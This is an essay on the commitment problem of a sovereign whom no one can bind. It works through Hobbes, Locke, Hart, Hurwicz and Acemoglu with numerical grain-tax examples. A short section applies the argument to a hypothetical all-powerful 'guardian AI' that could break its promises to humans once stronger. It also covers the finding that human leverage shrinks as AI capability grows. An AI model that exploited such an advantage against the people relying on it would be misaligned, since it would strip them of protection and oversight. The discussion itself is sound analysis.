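# The commitment problem of an enforcer with no higher enforcer above it

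## What makes a promise believable, and what changes when no one can enforce it?

A commitment problem arises when a party would gain if others believed its promise, but they doubt it because the party will benefit from breaking the promise once they have relied on it. Two traders with a court nearby can mostly avoid the problem, since each knows that the other can sue. The problem is harder for a government to solve, because it runs the courts. Thomas Hobbes concluded in the seventeenth century that no promise to subjects could bind a sovereign, and political theorists and economists have since debated how far he was right. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently begun to ask a similar question about machines far more capable than people.

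The force an enforcer needs to protect people can also be used to rob them. Haber, North and Weingast (2002) describe this problem in *The Poverty Trap*, a Hoover Institution article on why market reforms in the former Soviet Union and Latin America had not produced lasting growth. A market needs someone to enforce contracts and property rights. The enforcer must be able to make people accept its rulings, so in practice it is the government. But a government with that much force can also seize the property it protects or tax away all the income from it. It will often want to, because it needs money to survive and its supporters ask for favours at other people's expense. The argument also applies to other rights, since a government strong enough to free anyone from a private jail can also jail people itself.

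In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) concluded that thriving markets need institutions that "credibly commit the state to honor economic and political rights". It is not obvious what makes such a commitment credible.

### Promises and commitments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as an act by which a party binds itself, making it impossible or costly to break a promise after others have relied on it. The commitment is credible when others believe the party will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States might reassure its rivals if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage over them, uses the word more loosely. It calls any pledge about future conduct a commitment, and considers the pledge credible if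 adversaries believe it. But people also believe swindlers, so a credible commitment is better defined as a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep when the time comes.

According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat burdens its maker only if it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. A state that threatens war and gets its way never has to fight. But if a ruler promises low taxes and his subjects prosper as he hoped, he has to keep taxes low even though he is tempted to raise them once his subjects have done their part.

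Being open to punishment can help a party by making its promises believable. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, noticed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is useful because no one would lend to a company they could not sue. His other example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both men would benefit from a promise of silence, but neither can find a way to make it binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of his captor, giving the captor something to use against him later. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling looked back on how he came to the idea and quoted his early formula that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". A party that no one can sue, fine or blackmail cannot use this kind of weakness to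 make its promises believable.

### A ruler, a subject and an investment

For example, a subject has 10 units of coin or grain, which will grow to 30 if she invests them. The ruler promises to take 10 of the 30 as tax and leave her the other 20, but he commands the soldiers, so he could take all 30. If she does not invest, she keeps her 10 and he gets nothing.

| What happens | Subject gets | Ruler gets |
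|---|---|---|
| She does not invest | 10 | 0 |
| She invests and he keeps his promise | 20 | 10 |
| She invests and he breaks it | 0 | 30 |

Game theorists predict the outcome by starting from the last decision and working back, a method called backward induction. The ruler decides last, when the 30 already exists and he can take either 10 or all of it. If he cares only about what he receives, he takes it all. The subject can work this out before she invests. She would end up with 10 if she does nothing and 0 if she invests, so she does nothing. The ruler's promise doesn't change her decision, even though both of them would have been better off had she believed it and he kept it.

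The ruler may have meant his promise when he made it, but his position changed once the harvest was in. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a study of seventeenth-century England, describes the same problem in a loan to a sovereign. Parties can have strong reasons to make a bargain but weak reasons to honor it afterwards. Once the king has the money, there may be nothing to stop him from keeping it.

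Real subjects are seldom certain whether a ruler will keep his word. Suppose she thinks the probability that he will is *q*. Investing then brings her 20 × *q* on average, against a sure 10, so if she goes by averages she invests only when *q* is above one half. This illustrates North and Weingast's general claim that the more likely a sovereign seems to rewrite property rights for his own benefit, the lower the expected return on an investment and the less people invest. The example also has only one round. If the pair met every year, the ruler would risk losing future taxes by breaking his word, which might restrain him.

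### Adding someone who can punish the ruler

Now suppose a stronger party above the ruler fines him if he breaks his promise. Breaking it brings him 30 minus the fine and keeping it brings him 10, so he keeps it whenever the fine is more than 20. With a fine of 25, for instance, cheating would leave him with 5. The subject can work this out too, so she invests, and the ruler takes his 10 and pays no fine.

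This is third-party enforcement, which in theory solves the problem completely. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, North (1990) wrote that the ideal version requires a neutral party that can, at no cost, both tell whether someone has broken a contract and make the offender compensate the victim enough to make the breach unprofitable. He added that real enforcers seldom if ever meet these conditions.

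If the enforcer notices only half of all breaches, a fine of 25 costs the ruler 12.5 on average, so he cheats. To deter him, the fine must exceed 40. That is more than the entire 30 he could seize, so he would have to pay part of it from his other wealth. If he has none, the fine won't deter him. Schelling makes the same point about a contractor with no assets to pay damages. He also notes that some promises are nearly impossible to check, such as a country's agreement to stimulate its exports "as much as possible". A promise to respect someone's rights "as far as security allows" seems similarly hard to check.

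A deeper problem is that the enforcer may not be neutral. As North puts it, an enforcer is an agent with interests of its own. The ruler gains 20 by taking everything rather than his agreed 10, so he could pay the enforcer 15 to ignore the breach and still come out 5 ahead. Letting the enforcer keep the fines would make a fine of 25 more attractive than a bribe of 15, but the enforcer could then also profit by inventing breaches and fining an honest ruler. An enforcer strong enough to take 25 from the ruler is presumably also strong enough to take the 30 from both ruler and subject, so the subject's original worry about the ruler now applies to the enforcer. North's verdict on the state was gloomy: "If we cannot do without the state, we cannot do with it either."

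### The regress of enforcers

A second enforcer could watch the first, a third could watch the second, and so on. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked husbands for putting their wives under guard when the guards could not be trusted either. Plato, writing some five centuries before Juvenal, was more optimistic. In *The Republic*, Glaucon agrees with Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. If Juvenal is right, each level of guardians needs another above it, and enforcement looks impossible because no society has an infinite supply of guardians.

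Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic, for several reasons. Some rules need no human guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction and have the standing to correct others. Hurwicz called them intervenors and thought that they were rare but did exist. Voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corruption below him. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the third watching the second, the second watching the first, and the first watching the third.

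Hurwicz relied on what he called "casual empiricism", which is better evidence about the middle of a hierarchy than about the top. In one of his cases, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, and the arrests advanced their careers. This worked because someone could reward those officials. In his other example, voters can remove an official, but only while the people with guns respect the result, and Hurwicz says he is assuming free voting. He shows that the regress can end, but mostly through someone's power to reward or remove an official, or through the honesty of the people involved.

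In practice, the chain of enforcers stops somewhere. A sovereign is an enforcer with no other enforcer above it, whether it is a person, an assembly or a machine. The ruler who faces a fine is therefore not a sovereign, but the ruler in the first version of the example is, so no one can fine him.

### Will not, cannot, and how anyone would know

People who ask whether they can trust an enforcer with no one above it often confuse three questions: whether it will keep its word, whether it could make itself unable to break its word, and whether anyone else can tell.

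North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* distinguishes two kinds of credibility, following the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment has motivational credibility if the party still wants to honour it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if the party can no longer do otherwise, because someone compels it or because it has given up its freedom to choose. The standard illustration of imperative credibility is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the sailors obeyed his earlier order to ignore him over his later order to release him. A sovereign whose subordinates always follow the latest order cannot bind himself this way. North's own political example is a ruler who hands rights and coercive power to his subjects or their representatives, but such a ruler has begun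 to give up being the strongest party.

A promise can fail even when the promiser would keep it, if others cannot know that he would. Suppose that four rulers in ten are decent and would honour the bargain, but the subject cannot tell which kind she has. Investing brings her 8 on average, so she keeps her 10, and even a decent ruler loses the tax he would have earned by keeping his promise. Schelling's kidnapper faces the same problem if his prisoner would keep his word but cannot prove it. Others need to know about physical restraints too. Schelling mentions trucks with signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." The lock binds the driver, but a robber may still threaten him unless a sign shows that he does not control it.

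*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two ways a dominant United States could reassure its rivals. It could give them believable information that it would not want to trample them, or it could make trampling them unprofitable or impossible. Only the second can work if the United States does want to trample them, and then only if the arrangement holds and the rivals can see that it does.

### The same problem with a machine at the top

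A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system with enough power to protect human rights against any person, state or other AI. The idea is attractive because it would end the regress of enforcers with one that need not share the greed or fear of human rulers.

By definition, though, no one could fine the guardian. If it can stop every state from violating rights, it can also violate them itself, and no state could stop it. The people who build it or give it power are in the same position as the subject in the example, because they act first and the guardian decides afterwards. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds a point from the theory of war that makes the timing problem worse: a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

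In Mohseni's model, people stay at least as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage or the AI has enough alignment. Leverage is what a weaker party can withhold from a stronger one, or the harm it can do to it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals include what is good for the people it affects. The subject in the example has some leverage she did nothing to earn, because the ruler gets nothing unless she invests, and her 10 is safe if she refuses. A guardian might not need her investment, and might be able to take her 10 even if she refused. Mohseni assumes that human leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable. He defends this assumption but does not derive it.

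A machine may also have some advantages over a king. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot reliably forget at will. But they warn that a binding commitment can backfire badly, because it may leave no recourse when the stakes are high.

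## Why did Hobbes think a sovereign could not be bound by its promises?

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, Hobbes argued that people can live in peace only under a sovereign with no legal limits, and that such a sovereign owes them nothing by contract. He gave several arguments of varying quality. Some depend on what words such as "covenant" and "law" mean. Others concern what people would do if a ruler broke a promise, or if they disagreed about whether he had. The second kind matters more to a subject deciding whether to invest her grain.

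### Promises without a government

In Hobbes's state of nature, there is no government, and people judge for themselves what their safety requires. Chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, defines a covenant as an agreement in which at least one side will perform later and must be trusted to do so. In the state of nature, if neither side has performed yet, any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant, because whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes says that the "bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition, avarice, anger" unless people fear some power that can punish them. Under a government, the fear of being cheated is no longer reasonable, so the covenant holds.

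Hobbes thought that some promises were binding even in the state of nature. A prisoner of war released in return for a promised ransom owes the money, because he has already received his side of the bargain. So a duty can exist where no one will enforce it, but the captors still need some reason to expect payment. Hobbes could think of only two, fear of the consequences of breaking one's word and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thought such pride rare, especially in people who pursue wealth, command or sensual pleasure, so it is unlikely to restrain kings. That leaves fear, and in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he concludes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

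### A covenant the sovereign never makes

In chapter 17 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, people leave the state of nature by making an agreement with one another. Each person tells every other that he gives up his right to govern himself to a certain man or assembly, "on this condition, that thou give up thy right to him". This condition binds the other people, but the sovereign gains power from the agreement without promising anything, much as a child can benefit from a contract between her parents.

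In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes infers that the sovereign cannot break the covenant, because it is "only of one to another, and not of him to any of them". This legal argument is sound, but it shows only that the founding agreement contains no promise by the ruler, who could still make one later.

This argument also fits only one of the two ways in which Hobbes thought states begin. The other is conquest, in which a victor spares people who promise to obey him. In chapter 26, *Of Civill Lawes*, Hobbes says that these people covenant with the ruler himself, one by one. Pomona College's lecture notes, *Hobbes's Social Contract*, leave students to decide whether this is a problem for him. It may be a small one, because the victor performs his side immediately by letting them live and need not promise anything about taxes or courts.

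Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that people cannot bind a future ruler by demanding a promise before they hand over power. The ruler cannot contract with the multitude as a whole, because it is not yet one person. It becomes one only when everyone has the same representative, and that representative is the sovereign. Separate contracts with each person would not help either. The subjects authorise everything the sovereign does, so a subject who later complains of a breach is complaining about his own act.

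The claim that a multitude cannot act together before it has a sovereign is weak. Hobbes himself describes people choosing a sovereign by majority vote, so they can evidently act together without one. A student in the Pomona class made this objection, and the lecturer accepted it as a point of logic, though he doubted that a large society could govern itself by constant voting. But the people would need only one vote to accept a promise. Another set of notes from Pomona College contains the question of why the people could not appoint a representative who is not a sovereign. For example, a besieged town can send its mayor to agree the terms of surrender.

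The argument from authorisation depends on how much authority the subjects hand over. If a woman gives her brother control of all her money, including the right to cancel debts owed to her, he may cancel his own. She would do better to withhold that right. The Pomona notes contain the same objection to Hobbes, that the real question is why anyone would authorise a ruler to cancel his obligations to them.

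### No judge, and only one sword

Hobbes thought a sovereign could not be bound by its promises because no one could judge whether it had broken them. Suppose a ruler promises to raise taxes only for defence, then taxes his subjects to build a fortress that some of them consider a palace. They say he has broken his promise, and he and his friends say he has not. No judge has authority over both sides, so, as Hobbes puts it in chapter 18, "it returns therefore to the sword again". People set up a sovereign to escape this kind of fight.

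This argument is about incentives and consequences, and the Pomona notes call it Hobbes's best. Hobbes also argues that a covenant can constrain people only through the force of the public sword, which the sovereign holds. Even if the sovereign had signed a contract with a properly appointed representative of the people, he would have to punish himself for breaking it.

Hobbes's main evidence is the Civil War, which he blames on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared the powers of government. The Pomona notes also cite the political scientist Juan Linz, who observed in 1990 that, apart from the United States, only Chile had gone a century and a half under a presidential constitution without much disturbance, and Chile's democracy collapsed in the 1970s. When voters elect both a president and a congress, each can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle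 settles a serious dispute between them. However, few presidential republics are old enough for Linz's comparison. And even if undivided government is safer, it does not follow that the government must be free to break its word.

The lack of a judge also matters less when a breach is obvious. If a ruler promises to take a third of the harvest and takes all of it, no one needs a court to determine that he broke his promise. His subjects would still need some way to punish him.

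### Laws that the lawmaker can repeal

In chapter 26 Hobbes argues that the sovereign is not subject to the civil laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." This conceptual argument works for a promise that someone makes to himself. But Hobbes also says in chapter 14 that a promise ends when the promiser performs it or when the person he owes it to forgives him. A ruler who promises something to his subjects owes it to them, so the argument fails unless they have already authorised him to forgive his own debts.

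Hobbes also says that a man who can be free whenever he likes is free already. But freeing himself may take time or harm him in some way. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes lets a subject sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land under an existing law, before judges whom the sovereign appoints. The sovereign can end the suit by claiming the land by his power instead of under the law, but then everyone can see what he is doing. If the ruler in the example had to repeal a tax law in public before he could seize the whole harvest, the subject might have time to hide some of it.

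A stronger counterexample comes from Hobbes, in chapter 29, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*. The people of Athens made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. They had the power to repeal this law, but no one could safely suggest going back to war. The statesman Solon had to spread a rumour that he was mad, dress like a madman and make the proposal in verse. The Athenians had therefore bound themselves, though not well enough to stop Solon. A student in the Pomona class proposed a different device, a constitution that dissolves itself if anyone amends it to bring back slavery. The lecturer replied that a determined majority could repeal that clause first. A penalty like the Athenian one would make this harder if it also covered proposals to repeal the penalty.

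Hobbes told the story of the Athenian law as a warning, because the law nearly left Athens with a permanent enemy at its gates. In the same chapter he describes English kings who gave away powers, hoping to take them back later, and found that foreigners held them to their word. The Pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French supported the barons against King John. So Hobbes knew that a ruler's promises could constrain him. He thought that a ruler whom others can hold to a promise is no longer fully sovereign, and that his people will suffer for it. In chapter 18 he declares any grant of an essential power void unless the ruler openly renounces sovereignty. This makes "a sovereign cannot be bound" true largely by definition. A subject could accept that definition and still prefer a ruler who was less than fully sovereign.

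### The judge above the sovereign

Hobbes's best-known argument against binding the sovereign is the regress that Hurwicz later tried to stop. Hobbes says in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* that putting laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him with power to punish him. That judge is then a new sovereign, who needs a judge of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* presents this as a dilemma. If the judge's authority is limited, people can dispute whether the judge has overstepped it, and they need another judge. If it is unlimited, the judge is the absolute sovereign, and Hobbes has no objection.

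Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) treats this regress as central to Hobbes's case for absolute rule. The argument is mainly conceptual, but it assumes that a judge who can overrule the sovereign on one matter must rank above him on all matters. A court might instead have the last word on taxes and no say over war. Hobbes answers in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that the main powers of government are useless when divided. A ruler who gives up the army cannot enforce his courts' judgments, and one who gives up taxation cannot pay the army. England had divided these powers, leaving money to an assembly, command to one man and legislation to the consent of three parties. In chapter 29, Hobbes compares this arrangement to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side.

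Hobbes is right that whoever controls the money has power over the army. But an assembly can punish a king by refusing him money without ruling him in everything else, and the king may have some power over the assembly too. Hobbes predicted that such an arrangement would end in war, but the regress argument does not prove this.

### The restraints Hobbes leaves

Hobbes's sovereign still has duties. In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, natural law obliges him to look after the people's safety, by which Hobbes means a reasonably contented life as well as bare survival. He answers for this only to God. Hobbes argues in chapter 21 that when King David had the innocent Uriah killed, he wronged God but not Uriah, who had given him the right to do as he pleased. A devout ruler might take his duty to God seriously, but Hobbes observed in chapter 14 that people commonly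 fear other men more than they fear God, and the sovereign has no men above him to fear.

Subjects also keep the right to defend their own lives, because Hobbes thought no one could sensibly give it up. He points out that armed guards accompany criminals to execution even though the criminals consented to the law. Subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. But the right to resist an executioner does not stop the sovereign from sending one, and it does not protect a subject's grain. In chapter 29, Hobbes says that a subject's property rights hold against other subjects but not against the sovereign.

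The sovereign's own interest may restrain him more. "It is a weak sovereign that has weak subjects," Hobbes writes in chapter 30, since a ruler depends on them for soldiers and money. In chapter 18 he even blames heavy taxes on subjects who are reluctant to pay for their own defence. A ruler who will need his subjects next year has a reason to leave them something, but not necessarily the full 20 units he promised the investor in the example.

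### Locke's lions

John Locke thought that no sensible person would accept these terms. In section 93 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that defenders of absolute monarchy must think people so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes (their fellow subjects) but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions" (their rulers). In section 137, he argued that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men, because no one can be sure that the commander's will is any better than other people's, and his force is 100,000 times as great.

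Locke agreed with Hobbes that no judge stands between an absolute ruler and his subjects, but he concluded that they are therefore still in the state of nature with respect to each other, and that the subjects have armed the person most dangerous to them. He preferred to give lawmaking to an assembly whose members would then disperse and live under the laws they had passed.

Hobbes could answer that Locke should have compared the harm each side is likely to do rather than the harm it could do. The 100,000 separate men will fight and rob one another constantly. Their commander may leave most people alone, and Hobbes thought that the worst a government does is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. Suppose that everyone loses 10 units a year to lawlessness, while an absolute ruler takes 100 from some people and nothing from the rest. On average, people are better off under the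 ruler only if he robs fewer than one in ten of them each year.

Hobbes would also have asked who decides whether Locke's assembly has betrayed its trust. Locke said the people should judge, which to Hobbes would have meant settling the question by force. They disagreed about whether a limited government can keep the peace. The Pomona notes suggest testing Hobbes by looking for states that avoid civil war without a sovereign of his kind. Many constitutional democracies look like such states, though Hobbes would say that whoever can amend the constitution is the sovereign.

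### Hampton's dismissible ruler

A king depends on other people, such as soldiers, jailers and tax collectors, to exercise his power. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger describes how Hampton dealt with this. Everyone wants someone to catch dangerous criminals, but each person would rather leave the risk to others. Hampton compared the problem to one David Hume described, in which neighbours need to drain a meadow. In Zenzinger's simplified version, there are three neighbours, and two can do the work. If both of the others are going to help, the third would rather stay at home. If only one is, the third neighbour's help decides whether the meadow gets drained, and he may prefer working to living beside a bog. In the same way, people may agree to serve a sovereign when they see that he needs them. Zenzinger doubted that people too short-sighted to keep the peace would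 manage this.

Hampton thought that the subjects' support mattered after the founding as well. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) outlines the theory she attributed to Hobbes, in which subjects give up all their rights and stand to the sovereign as slaves to a master. She thought this theory was fundamentally flawed because, on Hobbes's own view of human nature, people cannot give up the right to defend themselves. To use that right, they must judge when they are in danger, so each of them goes on deciding whether to obey. The sovereign therefore rules only while enough of them choose to obey, which makes him less like a master and more like an agent whom his employers can dismiss. According to Zenzinger, she believed that Hobbes had seen the difficulty and sketched a fallback contract that made the sovereign this kind of agent.

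Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, had seen this too, and called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hobbes comes close to admitting the point in chapter 30, where he writes that the sovereign's rights "cannot be maintained by any civil law, or terror of legal punishment", because people who think they are strong enough will treat punishment as an attack and fight back. He therefore wanted the state to set aside regular days, like the Jewish sabbath, for teaching people why they should obey.

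If Hampton is right, a sovereign does have something to lose by breaking his promises. But a ruler can depend on some people and ignore others. A gang leader needs his gang, but he is not an agent of the shopkeepers he robs, and a king with a loyal army may be in a similar position. A subject who stops obeying on her own will probably go to prison, so dismissing a ruler takes many people acting at once. Later theorists modeled how people might coordinate to do this, but Hobbes tried to rule out such resistance. In chapter 21 of Leviathan, he says that no one may resist the sovereign's sword to defend another person, even an innocent one. He makes an exception for people who already face death together, as rebels do, but it applies only once the rebellion has started.

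### Hart's shared rule

If a ruler's power depends on how other people behave, the chain of judges may not need to end in a person. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was criticizing John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who, like Hobbes, explained law as the commands of a sovereign. Hart noticed that a new king's first command can be law before anyone has formed a habit of obeying him. People must already accept a rule about who succeeds to the throne, and the new king cannot have created that rule.

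Hart called the basic rule officials use to identify their country's laws the "rule of recognition". His English example was that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No higher rule makes this rule valid. It exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who do not.

A rule about which laws the courts recognise can limit a lawmaker without putting another lawmaker above him. If a country's courts do not recognise laws that take property without compensation, its legislature has no power to make one. Nor can it repeal the rule by ordinary legislation, because the courts would not recognise the repeal either. Even the people who can amend a constitution have final authority only when they follow the amendment procedure.

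Hobbes would have asked who interprets the rule. In chapter 26 of Leviathan, he warns that a crafty interpreter can give a law a meaning its maker never intended, and so "becomes the Legislator". Judges who decide what a rule of recognition covers have some of this power. Officials could also share a rule that whatever a general orders is law, which would not limit the general at all. Hart showed that the regress can stop without an unlimited ruler at the top, but a limiting rule works only while officials follow it. A tax collector whom a king orders to seize the whole harvest may know that the order is unlawful, but he has little to gain by refusing if he expects every other collector to obey.

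## What do both sides lose when the strongest party cannot promise?

Hobbes and Locke argued mostly about what subjects risk under a ruler whom no one can bind. But the ruler in the grain example also loses, because a subject who does not trust him invests nothing and leaves him nothing to tax. Both would gain from a deal. The Coase theorem, a result in economics, explains why two neighbours in a similar position would usually reach one, but it depends on enforceable agreements, and no one can enforce an agreement against the ruler.

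### Smoke, laundry and courts

Suppose smoke from a workshop does 60 worth of damage a year to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost the workshop 20 a year to run. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the workshop runs the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the workshop has a legal right to make smoke, the laundry can pay it 40 a year to run the filter, which leaves each of them 20 a year better off than with the smoke. The filter runs either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

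The general form of the Coase theorem, based on an argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960, holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree to contracts that produce the largest total benefit, whoever held the rights at the start.

These contracts need an enforcer. If the laundry pays in January, the workshop can save 20 by turning the filter off. If the laundry pays in December, it can get a year of clean air and then refuse to pay. Normally either could sue. Without a court they might never agree, and the laundry would lose 60 a year so that the workshop could save 20. Weekly payments could reduce the risk, but not if the workshop had to buy an expensive filter at the start.

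### The political version

The political Coase theorem is the claim that political bargaining leads to efficient policies whoever holds power. Suppose a king closes a port to protect a friend's monopoly, and the country loses more than the friend gains. Even a selfish king should prefer to open the port, because he could tax the extra trade, pay his friend more than the monopoly was worth and keep the rest.

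Acemoglu (2003), in *Why not a political Coase theorem?*, names two scholars who defended limited forms of the claim. Gary Becker argued in the 1980s that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies. Donald Wittman argued in 1995 that democracies with rational voters generally produce efficient results. Acemoglu remarks that Wittman's reasoning relies so little on democratic institutions that it could also apply to dictatorships.

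Acemoglu writes a society's output as *Y = F(X, P)*, where *X* stands for conditions such as geography and *P* for policies and institutions. If the theorem is right, each society ends up near the *P* that makes *Y* largest given its own *X*, so policies can differ between countries. Indonesia was poorer and more corrupt than Hong Kong, but a defender of the theorem could reply that each had the institutions that suited it and that the difference in *X* explains the difference in wealth.

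Acemoglu compares this view with two others. In theories of differing beliefs, leaders want the best policy but disagree about what it is, and some of them are wrong. He calls this a modified political Coase theorem, because no one knowingly picks a policy that harms society as a whole. In theories of social conflict, the people in power knowingly pick such a policy because it leaves them better off. Acemoglu favours these theories, but they have to explain why the powerful, if they care only about their own income, don't choose the efficient policy and take a larger share of the larger total.

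### Two promises that no one can enforce

Acemoglu argues that a deal between a ruler and citizens would need an enforceable contract, and the state enforces most contracts. When the state is a party, no one else can hold it to the terms. Hobbes had already seen that a sovereign would have to punish himself for breaking his word. Acemoglu adds that a ruler who gives up power cannot rely on the citizens' promises either.

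In the grain example, the ruler could offer to disband his army in return for a pension of 12 from the harvest, instead of promising to take only 10.

| Deal | Subject should get | Ruler should get | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps power and promises to take only 10 | 20 | 10 | The ruler, by taking all 30 |
| He gives up power and she promises him 12 | 18 | 12 | The subject, by paying nothing |
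| No deal | 10 | 0 | No one |

Either deal would leave both the ruler and the subject better off than no deal. But once the ruler has disbanded his army, he cannot collect the pension, and the subject can keep all 30. He can foresee this, so he keeps the army, and she doesn't invest. They could set up a court to make her pay, but then the ruler would have to trust whoever controlled the court.

She might try paying him before he disbands the army, but she has only 10 units and needs them for the investment, and he could take the money and keep his soldiers. If someone lent her a large sum, she could hand it over as the soldiers left. This would solve the timing problem, but the former ruler would still need the new government not to take his money.

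Acemoglu also built a formal model in which a ruler can seize anything citizens produce for the market but cannot tax what they produce outside it. A citizen who works for the market and keeps the proceeds creates a surplus of *α* per period, after the cost of effort. Production outside the market is less efficient and creates a surplus of only *αb*, where *b* is below 1. If citizens expect the ruler to take everything, they leave the market, and society loses *α*(1 − *b*) per citizen. With *α* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, for example, the surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

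A ruler who could bind himself could tax each citizen up to the missing 0.3 without driving anyone out of the market, so his inability to promise can cost him that much per citizen. The ruler in the model also has income from natural resources, whatever the citizens do. That income may make him rich, but he still forgoes the same 0.3 from each citizen.

In Acemoglu's model, the ruler can levy any tax, including a fixed sum per person that would not discourage work. The waste therefore comes from the inability to make enforceable promises rather than from limits on taxation. If either side could make such a promise, production would be efficient whoever held power.

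*The Political Coase Theorem*, by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, tested this mechanism in a laboratory experiment. Players with more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes, even when committing required them to redistribute political power. This supports the theory's claim about what happens when promises become binding, but the experimenters made the promises binding, and a sovereign has no one above him to do that.

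### The two Koreas and the former colonies

Acemoglu also needed to show that real societies persistently choose harmful institutions. In 1999, opening a medium-sized business cost over 200 times as much in the Dominican Republic as in the United States, relative to average income. But a defender of the political Coase theorem could say that Dominican conditions made these barriers sensible. Simple comparisons were therefore not enough, so Acemoglu looked for accidents of history that gave similar places different institutions.

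Korea is his simplest case. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided a country with one language and culture along the 38th parallel. The North had more heavy industry, and in 1950 income per person was about $770 (in 1990 dollars) in both halves. The North then abolished most private property while the South kept it. By the late 1990s, income per person was about $12,150 in the South and $1,180 in the North.

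This is strong evidence against the plain political Coase theorem, although the two states also had different allies and trading partners. It is weaker evidence against the view that countries choose different policies because their leaders hold different beliefs, since Kim Il Sung may have sincerely expected communism to make the North rich. Acemoglu accepts this for the early years, but argues that by the 1980s or 1990s the North's leaders could see that their policies had failed and kept them because reform would have threatened their own position.

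His second case relies on his work with Simon Johnson and James Robinson on European colonies. For every 1,000 Europeans kept in a colony before 1850, about 9 a year died in New Zealand, 130 in Jamaica and 500 in West Africa, largely because of malaria and yellow fever. Where Europeans could survive, they settled in large numbers and set up institutions that protected their own property. Elsewhere they tended to build states for extracting labour and minerals. The risk that a government would seize property was still much higher in the late twentieth century where early settlers had died at high rates. The three economists estimated that improving Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

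The estimate assumes that old death rates affect modern incomes only through institutions. Acemoglu defends this by pointing out that local people had more immunity. Indian troops in Bengal and Madras died at about the same rate as British troops in Britain, while British troops there died several times as often. But settlers also brought schooling and business contacts, which could have raised incomes directly.

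The colonies are better evidence than Korea against the idea that institutions differ because beliefs differ, since Puritans built both kinds. English Puritans founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630 in search of religious and economic freedom. At about the same time, another group of Puritans settled Providence Island in the Caribbean, where they immediately adopted slavery and made most of their money by attacking Spanish ships. They are unlikely to have thought slavery was good for the slaves.

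Neither case shows that a lack of credible promises caused the harm. Slave owners could in theory have freed their slaves in return for a share of the freed people's later earnings. In Acemoglu's theory, such a deal would fail because the owners could not have trusted the freed people to keep paying. But the owners may also have thought slavery more profitable, or have been unwilling to treat slaves as people to bargain with. Acemoglu allows that other obstacles to efficient bargains may matter too.

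### Giving people the vote

A ruler who cannot make a believable promise may hand over some power instead. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why European elites in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries gave poorer people the vote, even though they could expect the new voters to tax them.

In their model a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the rich, but only in occasional periods of unrest, and a revolution destroys part of the country's wealth. When unrest comes, the rich can pay the poor to stay calm. The rich would like to promise that the payments will continue, but they will have no reason to pay once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote lets the majority set taxes in quiet years too.

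Suppose that a revolution would bring each poor family 5 units a year permanently. The rich can pay each family up to 8, but they pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is one year in ten, the payments average at most 0.8 a year, so the poor do better to revolt while they can. If it is nine years in ten, the payments can average 7.2, and the poor can accept them. With the vote, the poor could award themselves 8 every year. The rich prefer occasional payments to giving up power, but they would give up power to avoid losing everything in a revolution.

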